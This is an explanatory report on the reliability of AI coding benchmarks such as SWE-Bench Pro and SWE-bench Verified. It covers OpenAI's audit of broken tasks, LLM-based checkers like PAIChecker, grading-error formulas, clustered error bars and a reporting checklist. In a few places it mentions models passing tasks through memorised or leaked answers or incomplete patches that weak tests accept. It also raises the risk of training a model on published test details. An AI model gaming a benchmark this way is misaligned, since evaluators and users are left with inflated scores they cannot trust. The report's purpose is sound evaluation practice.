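Scale AI, which built SWE-Bench Pro, doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply to the audit. It had already removed outdated tests in February, including some that required the year to be 2025, according to the news list on the project's GitHub page, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* criticizes other benchmarks for throwing out ambiguous issues, so Scale AI could argue that some gaps in its descriptions are deliberate. That would be a fair defense of a vague task, but not of a test that contradicts the description.

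Others questioned the timing. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reports that OpenAI disowned the benchmark right after Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 overtook GPT-5.5 on it. Critics complained that OpenAI had treated the test as an authority while its models were winning. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the audit to July 8 and notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same week. OpenAI did have something to gain, since The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's coding index and between 64 and 84 on the other tests.

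Most of the evidence suggests that the flaws are real, though the suspicion is reasonable. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in mid-June. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 announcement, in April, carried a note beside the SWE-Bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization." Reviewing 286 tasks five times each takes 1,430 reviews, which would be hard to organize in the few days after a rival's result. People outside OpenAI also found many faulty tests in the same tasks.

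As Ganhotra notes, OpenAI published only its findings. It could have settled most of this by also publishing the label for each task, because anyone could then have removed the 249 tasks and checked whether GPT-5.5 gained more than Grok 4.5.

### How accurate are automatic checkers?

An audit with five engineers per task is too expensive to repeat for every benchmark, so researchers have built checkers that use language models. SPICE (Oliva and colleagues, 2025) has a model apply the rating scales that the engineers used for SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-rebench V2* notes that SPICE combines several passes over each task into one label. On 110 tasks, SPICE matched the engineers' majority label 87.3% of the time for the clarity of the issue, but only 68.5% for the tests.

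Wang, Xu and He built PAIChecker after reading SWE-bench Verified. Three agents first look for different kinds of mismatch. One compares the issue with its discussion, another compares it with the pull request's stated purpose, and the third searches GitHub for earlier and later pull requests on the same problem. A coordinator then drops mismatch labels with weak evidence, and a final agent checks the remaining ones against the code. In a mypy task, for instance, the pull request listed four issues as fixed. The final agent found that all four were the same bug and removed the label.

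PAIChecker agreed with people on up to 92.1% of SWE-Gym and 91.7% of SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in other languages. It costs between $0.08 and $0.23 per task. But a checker that approved every task in SWE-bench Multilingual would already score 75.7%, because that is the share of good tasks. Accuracy also hides the type of mistake. The set has 73 mismatched tasks:

| Model behind PAIChecker | Accuracy | Mismatched tasks missed | Good tasks flagged |
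|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 6 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 19 | 7 |

If engineers will read every flagged task, the Claude version is clearly better, since reading 19 good tasks takes a few days, while a bad task that goes unflagged stays in the benchmark. If a program will delete flagged tasks automatically, the choice is less obvious.

The accuracy figures for SPICE and PAIChecker can't be compared directly, because the tools look for different things. Wang, Xu and He ran both on 644 SWE-Gym tasks. SPICE flagged 143 and PAIChecker flagged 281, with only 78 in common. If each tool had flagged the same number of tasks at random, they would have had about 62 in common. The agreement formula given earlier puts κ at about 0.1, so a clean result from one tool barely helps predict what the other would find.

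Like SPICE, newer tools judge descriptions better than tests. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* presents ExLabel, which learns from earlier human labels instead of following a fixed list of rules. On average, ExLabel wrongly flags 3.3% of clear descriptions and 15.1% of adequate tests. Its test set contains only tasks on which all the human labelers agreed, so it would probably make more errors on borderline cases.

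A checker can also flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* cites a comparison of checkers' flags with maintainer-confirmed defects, in which counting every flag on a faulty task as a success overstated the share of defects found by up to 54 percentage points. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes another checker and warns that its confidence labels "still require expert adjudication."

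Some flaws can be found without a model to judge the tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Claude Code and Codex audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench and agreed well on the main type of defect (κ = 0.80). Cheaper models agreed poorly on tasks that had stopped working because the outside world had changed (κ between 0.21 and 0.41), but this did no harm because running the reference solution finds all of those tasks.

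### Passes need auditing too

OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that a model had trouble with. This is an efficient way to find overly strict tests, but it can't find many weak ones, because a wrong repair that passes is counted as a success.

Models can pass many broken tasks, as happened on SWE-Bench Pro. The best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. OpenAI's engineers marked all but 482 tasks as broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have guessed the hidden details, remembered them, found the fix in the repository's history or written an incomplete repair that weak tests accepted. The only way to find out is to read the passing runs.

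*Veritas* (2026) describes using deliberately wrong answers to find weak graders. For DeepSWE, the researchers removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patch. In 36 of 106 tasks, the grader still gave full marks to an incomplete patch. Some of the removed blocks may have been tidying that the task didn't need, but a third of the tasks is a lot. Across the six benchmarks they audited, graders were more often too lenient than too strict.

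Auditing only failures also pushes the corrected score in one direction. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%. Reviewers read all 100 failures and find that 30 were correct repairs, which raises the score to 86%. Then they read 100 randomly chosen passes and find that 15 were wrong. That suggests about 60 wrong repairs among the 400 passes, and the score falls to 74%. In general, if *P* is the pass rate, *x* the share of passes that are wrong and *y* the share of failures that are correct, then

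corrected score = *P*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *P*)*y*

This gives 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 74%, with a margin of error of about 5 points from sampling the passes. The sample has to be random, because reviewers who pick suspicious passes will overestimate how many are wrong.

Datacurve, the maker of the rival benchmark DeepSWE, seems to have sampled tasks at random for its May 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro. According to CodingFleet, it ran three attempts at each of 30 tasks and reported that the grader was wrong 32% of the time. Attempts at the same task tend to be misgraded together, so with 30 tasks the true rate could plausibly be between about a fifth and a half.

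### A minimal audit

For a benchmark of about 500 tasks, an auditor could do the following:

1. Run the reference patch, an empty patch and the reference patch with one block missing on every task.
2. Run at least one automatic checker on every task. At PAIChecker's prices, this costs about $115 at most.
3. Draw the four random samples in the table. Take the repairs from at least three different models, with no more than one repair per task in each sample.
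4. Have two engineers review each item separately, before they see the checker's output, and a third settle disagreements.
5. Repair or retire the faulty tasks, repeat step 1, and release the result under a new version number with a label for every task reviewed.

| Random sample | Size | What it measures | Example of the precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that the checker flagged | 50 | How many flags are right | 30 right: between 46% and 72% |
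| Tasks that it didn't flag | 50 | How many flaws it missed | None found: probably under 6% |
| Repairs that the grader accepted | 100 | False acceptances | 15 wrong: between 9% and 23% |
| Repairs that the grader rejected | 50 | False rejections | 15 correct: between 19% and 44% |

The total is 500 reviews, which at an hour each would take one engineer about three months. That is roughly a third of the reviewing that OpenAI paid for in July. With less money, it's better to cut the other samples before the accepted repairs, because errors in that row affect a model's score the most when it passes most tasks.

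Zhu and colleagues also recommend inspecting odd results from trial runs. If every agent fails a task that looks easy, the task may be impossible, and if agents solve only the hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut. The auditor should not add these tasks to the random samples, because that would make the estimated share of flawed tasks too high.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra wants every published score to come with the results of such work, a rule he states as "no leaderboard without an audit trail." The trail would include the leakage checks and the second score on a cleaner subset mentioned earlier. It would also describe how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, and how much uncertainty remains.

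The second score can matter even when few tasks are faulty. When Wang, Xu and He removed their 68 mismatched tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the pass rates of 131 leaderboard entries rose by 2.8 points on average. Of these, 84 changed rank, mostly by one or two places, and nine of the top ten positions changed. But removing only tasks that models fail would raise every score, so the subset is cleaner only if the auditors also looked for weak tests.

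If the audit trail for a public benchmark lists the unstated details in each test, a company could train its model to supply them. The maintainers could reduce this risk by repairing the tests first and publishing the old labels with the new version.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, which nobody else can check. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, for instance, it reported 73.1% on the Expert-SWE (Internal) test without explaining what the test contained or how the company had vetted the tasks. OpenAI could keep the tasks secret and still publish how many tasks engineers had read, how often the engineers disagreed with the grader, and whether the grader had been too strict or too lenient.

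## Calculating and reporting scores

An audit measures how often a grader is wrong. Readers also need to know how those errors affect the score, how much of the score is due to chance, and whether the scores listed beside it come from the same kind of test.

### What grading errors do to a comparison

With *c* as a model's true repair rate and *r* and *a* as the oracle's false-rejection and false-acceptance rates, the earlier formula for the pass rate simplifies to

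pass rate = *a* + *c*(1 − *a* − *r*)

A model that repairs nothing still scores *a*, and each extra point of real ability adds less than a point to the score. If the oracle has the same error rates for two models, then

difference in pass rates = (*c*₁ − *c*₂)(1 − *a* − *r*)

With *r* = 10% and *a* = 15%, the factor is 0.75. A model that repairs 70% of the tasks scores 67.5% and one that repairs 60% scores 60%, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7.5. A builder would need about 1.8 times as many tasks to detect the smaller gap as reliably.

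An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve for the true repair rate:

*c* = (pass rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If *a* is 44%, as the stricter SWE-ABS tests implied for the leading agent, and *r* is 10%, each point of error in the pass rate becomes more than two points in the corrected score. The correction can also give a repair rate above 100%. With *a* = 15% and *r* = 10%, this happens at any pass rate above 90%, and it means that those error rates don't fit that model.

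Unequal error rates can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A repairs 70% of the tasks and model B repairs 65%. The oracle accepts 15% of the wrong repairs from both, but it rejects 20% of A's correct repairs and only 10% of B's, because B happens to use the same function names as the original developers. A scores 60.5% and B scores 63.8%.

Real leaderboards show smaller versions of this. After Yu, Zhu and colleagues added tests and repaired SWE-bench's log reader, Amazon's Q Developer fell from 55% to 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified and a tool called devlo fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, so the top two tied. The stricter tests of Yu, Cao and colleagues moved the second-placed agent to first. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean no change in order.

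Outside coding, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) corrected a scoring program for the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The program had checked each agent's work only after the benchmark reset the database to the reference solution. After the correction, average success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, individual agents' scores dropped by 24 to 34 points, and a different agent ranked first.

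Error rates vary even more when a language model does the grading. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three models judge patches from 35 agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95% of the patches that failed the tests, depending on which agent wrote them. All three judges tended to accept failed patches from stronger agents more often, which exaggerates the gap between strong and weak agents. Some of those acceptances may be right, since strong agents probably write more correct repairs that strict tests reject.

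Auditing each model's repairs separately is therefore safer than borrowing an error rate. The share of accepted repairs that are wrong transfers especially poorly between models, because it depends on the model's ability. With *r* = 10% and *a* = 15%, 10% of the accepted repairs are wrong for a model that repairs 60% of the tasks, and 28% for a model that repairs 30%. Small audits also give imprecise estimates. METR found that the SWE-bench grader had rejected valid patches in 1 of 27 issues (3.7%), but a sample of that size is consistent with a true share as high as 18%.

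### Why models can score above the ceiling

SWE-bench Verified has a ceiling of 83.6% only if models fail all 82 tasks that OpenAI found flawed. If the model with the best score at the time, 80.9%, passed none of them, it solved 97% of the other 418. If it passed 31, the number of almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, it solved 89% of the other 418. The overall score therefore doesn't show how close the model was to solving every sound task.

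The best score had risen by six points, or 30 tasks, in the previous six months. A model could gain that much just by learning to pass tasks like those 31.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro implies a maximum score of about 70% (72.6% by the agents' labels and 65.9% by the engineers'), yet the best model scored 80.3%. It therefore earned at least 7.7 points on tasks the agents had judged broken, or at least 14.4 points by the engineers' labels.

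A model can score above the ceiling partly because the "broken" tasks include low-coverage ones, which raise scores. There are about 69 of these by the engineers' labels and 30 by the agents'. Counting them all as passes raises the ceiling to about 75% with the engineers' labels and 77% with the agents'. The best model passes about 587 tasks, still 36 more than the first ceiling and 26 more than the second.

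The real number is probably higher, since no model solves every sound task. If the model solved 90% of the 482 tasks that the engineers left unmarked, and all 69 with weak tests, it must have passed 84 of the other 180, nearly half. Reviewers may have marked some fair tasks as broken, but leaked answers probably explain some of these passes too.

So the ceiling applies only to a model that fails every broken task. A score on the sound tasks would be more useful, but the totals aren't enough to calculate it. The best model passed 587 tasks, and depending on how many of the 249 broken tasks are among them, its score on the other 482 could be anything from 70% to 100%.

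### How wide the error bars should be

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger population of possible tasks. The error bar then shows how far the score might move if someone drew a different set. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

By this formula, GPT-5-mini's score of 18.9% on the 567 tasks of CI-Repair-Bench has a margin of error of 3.2 points. But the tasks aren't independent, because they come from only 103 projects, and tasks from one project share its tools, its style rules and sometimes the cause of the failure. A model that can fix one failure in the agno project will probably fix others there.

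Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors. Each task gets a score *s* of 1 or 0, and the calculation adds a term for every pair of tasks *i* and *j* from the same project:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (independent) + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *p*)(*s*ⱼ − *p*)

If a model tends to pass or fail a project's tasks together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

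If two tasks from the same project have an average correlation of ρ, the formula simplifies to

margin = independent margin × √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

For projects of equal size, *m* is the number of tasks in each, which is 567 / 103 = 5.5 here. With ρ = 0.2, the margin grows from 3.2 to 4.4 points. For projects of unequal size, *m* is the sum of the squared project sizes divided by *n*, so large projects count for more. In CI-Repair-Bench, *m* is about 26, mainly because of the two largest projects, agno and axolotl.

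| Correlation within projects | Margin if all 103 projects had equal shares | Margin with the actual shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.05 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | about 8 |

With ρ = 0.2 and each project's actual share of the tasks, GPT-5-mini's repair rate on similar projects could be between about 11% and 27%. The 0.2 is an assumption. Muna and colleagues publish each project's number of tasks but not its repair rate, so readers can't estimate the correlation from the paper.

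SWE-Bench Pro has a bigger problem, because its public tasks come from only 11 projects. Scale Labs calculates its margins as if the tasks were independent, which gives about 3.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 43.7%. If results on tasks from the same project had a correlation of just 0.05, the margin would be about 7.4 points, even with the same number of tasks from each project. Eleven projects are too few to measure that correlation well. Narrowing the margin would take tasks from new projects, because more tasks from the same 11 would hardly help.

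The ordinary formula also fails on small groups, which matters for scores by failure type. GPT-5-mini repaired none of the 48 package-installation failures, so the formula gives a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars with fewer than a few hundred tasks. The Wilson interval, which works better on small samples, runs from 0% to about 7% for package installation. For type checking, where the model repaired one of two failures, it runs from 9% to 91%.

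### Is one model really ahead?

Two models that attempt the same tasks are easier to compare than their separate error bars suggest, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores. A paired test ignores the tasks on which the models agree and counts only those that one of them solved. If one model alone solved *b* tasks and the other alone solved *d*, the difference is hard to attribute to chance when

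|*b* − *d*| > 1.96 × √(*b* + *d*)

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, ran an exact version of this test on the top 30 entries for SWE-bench Verified. Neighboring entries typically differed by one task in total but had different outcomes on 61 tasks. To pass the test with 61 disagreements, their totals would have to differ by more than 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points. None of the 29 neighboring pairs passed. The entries may still differ in quality, but 500 tasks are too few to separate them. On the original SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, where the scores were much further apart, the test separated 14 of 23 pairs.

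On CI-Repair-Bench, GPT-5-mini repaired 107 tasks and DeepSeek-Coder 90. By the same formula, that gap is convincing only if the two models repaired at least 61 of the same tasks. The published totals don't show how many they had in common. The calculation also treats tasks as independent, so a cautious evaluator would also compare the models project by project. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

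The top score on a leaderboard also tends to be too high, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They drew thousands of random samples of tasks, ranked the entries on each, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. After scaling for sample size, they concluded that the 79.2% scored by the two leaders was about 0.9 points too high. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

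Their method produced a leading group of 13 entries that the benchmark can't reliably order, while Liu and colleagues' rule produced a group of 8. Because the size depends on the rule, a leaderboard that publishes such groups should also publish the rule it used.

### When two scores are comparable

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from quite different evaluations. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, reviewed 66 repair systems and found that published results differed in the benchmark variant, the underlying model, the number of attempts, the help given in finding the fault and the strength of the tests. They compare scores only where these conditions match.

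Martinez and Franch found a median score of 32% on SWE-bench Lite and 46.6% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's engineers had removed unsolvable and overly hard tasks from Verified, which probably explains part of the gap. Verified also received more of the recent entries, which use better models.

**Attempts.** A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so a best-of-five score can't be compared with a single-attempt score. Averaging several runs makes the score more precise without inflating it. In an example of Miller's, where difficulty is spread evenly, two runs per task reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half.

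**Agent software.** The program that runs a model, often called a scaffold, gives it tools and controls what it sees. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 Verified tasks with nine different scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top 30 entries span only 8.8 points. One scaffold, submitted three times with the same model, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. These results come from a public leaderboard, and some teams worked harder on their scaffolds than others, so scaffold design alone may not explain the whole range.

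In a cleaner comparison, Muna and colleagues changed only the log-reading step, using a keyword search instead of the model. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 18.9% to 10.6%, below the 15.9% that DeepSeek-Coder achieved with the original step. Running the whole benchmark cost $62 with the keyword search, compared with $295 with the original step.

Limits on time, turns and spending also affect scores. When SWE-Bench Pro came out, Scale Labs reported 23.3% for GPT-5. Its later leaderboard, which allows up to 250 turns and has no spending cap, lists GPT-5 at 36.3% with high reasoning effort. Some of the later rise to 80.3% may therefore come from more generous setups.

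Evaluators can avoid much of this by running every model in one setup, as the Center for AI Safety does on SWE-Bench Pro. A uniform setup may still suit some models better than others. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch gave the benchmark a new version number, re-evaluated key models and stopped showing the old results by default.

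Evaluators can reasonably rerun a task because GitHub was down, but rerunning it because the patch failed gives the model a second attempt. They should decide before the run which errors allow a retry and apply the same rule to every model.

**Missing results.** GPT-5-mini made 107 repairs, which is 18.9% of the 567 tasks but 23.5% of the 455 patches that applied cleanly. Muna and colleagues divide by all 567, the stricter choice, and count a CI run that couldn't start as a failure. If 20 runs had failed to start, leaving them out would raise the score to 19.6%. Liu and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to count missing results and publishing the number missing beside the score. The same applies to tasks with broken environments.

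### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a published score needs, filled in for GPT-5-mini on CI-Repair-Bench.

| What to report | GPT-5-mini on CI-Repair-Bench |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, version and date of the run | All 567 tasks; no version number or run date |
| Model and agent software | August 2025 version, in Muna and colleagues' three-stage procedure |
| Attempts, retries and cost | One patch per task; retry rule unknown; $295 |
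| Score, with the count | 107 of 567 (18.9%) |
| Missing results | Counted as failures; number unknown |
| Error bar | 3.2 points if tasks are independent; about 8 if the correlation within projects is 0.2 |
| Score by failure type, with counts | From 0 of 48 for package installation to 43 of 121 for formatting |
| Paired comparison with the next model | 17 tasks ahead of DeepSeek-Coder; number of shared repairs unknown |
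| False acceptances and false rejections | No audit |
| Score on the audited subset | No audit |
| Leakage | The tasks are older than the model |

Scores on the audited subset should leave out the same tasks for every model. Their margin of error will be wider because fewer tasks remain. In SWE-Bench Pro, for example, removing the 249 tasks that the engineers found broken would widen it by about a quarter.

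Some of the gaps in the right-hand column would take almost no work to fill. A file with one row per task, giving the project, the failure types and each model's result, would let any reader calculate the shared repairs, the correlation within projects and the number of missing results. The audit takes the most work, and its labels can go in the same file once it is done.
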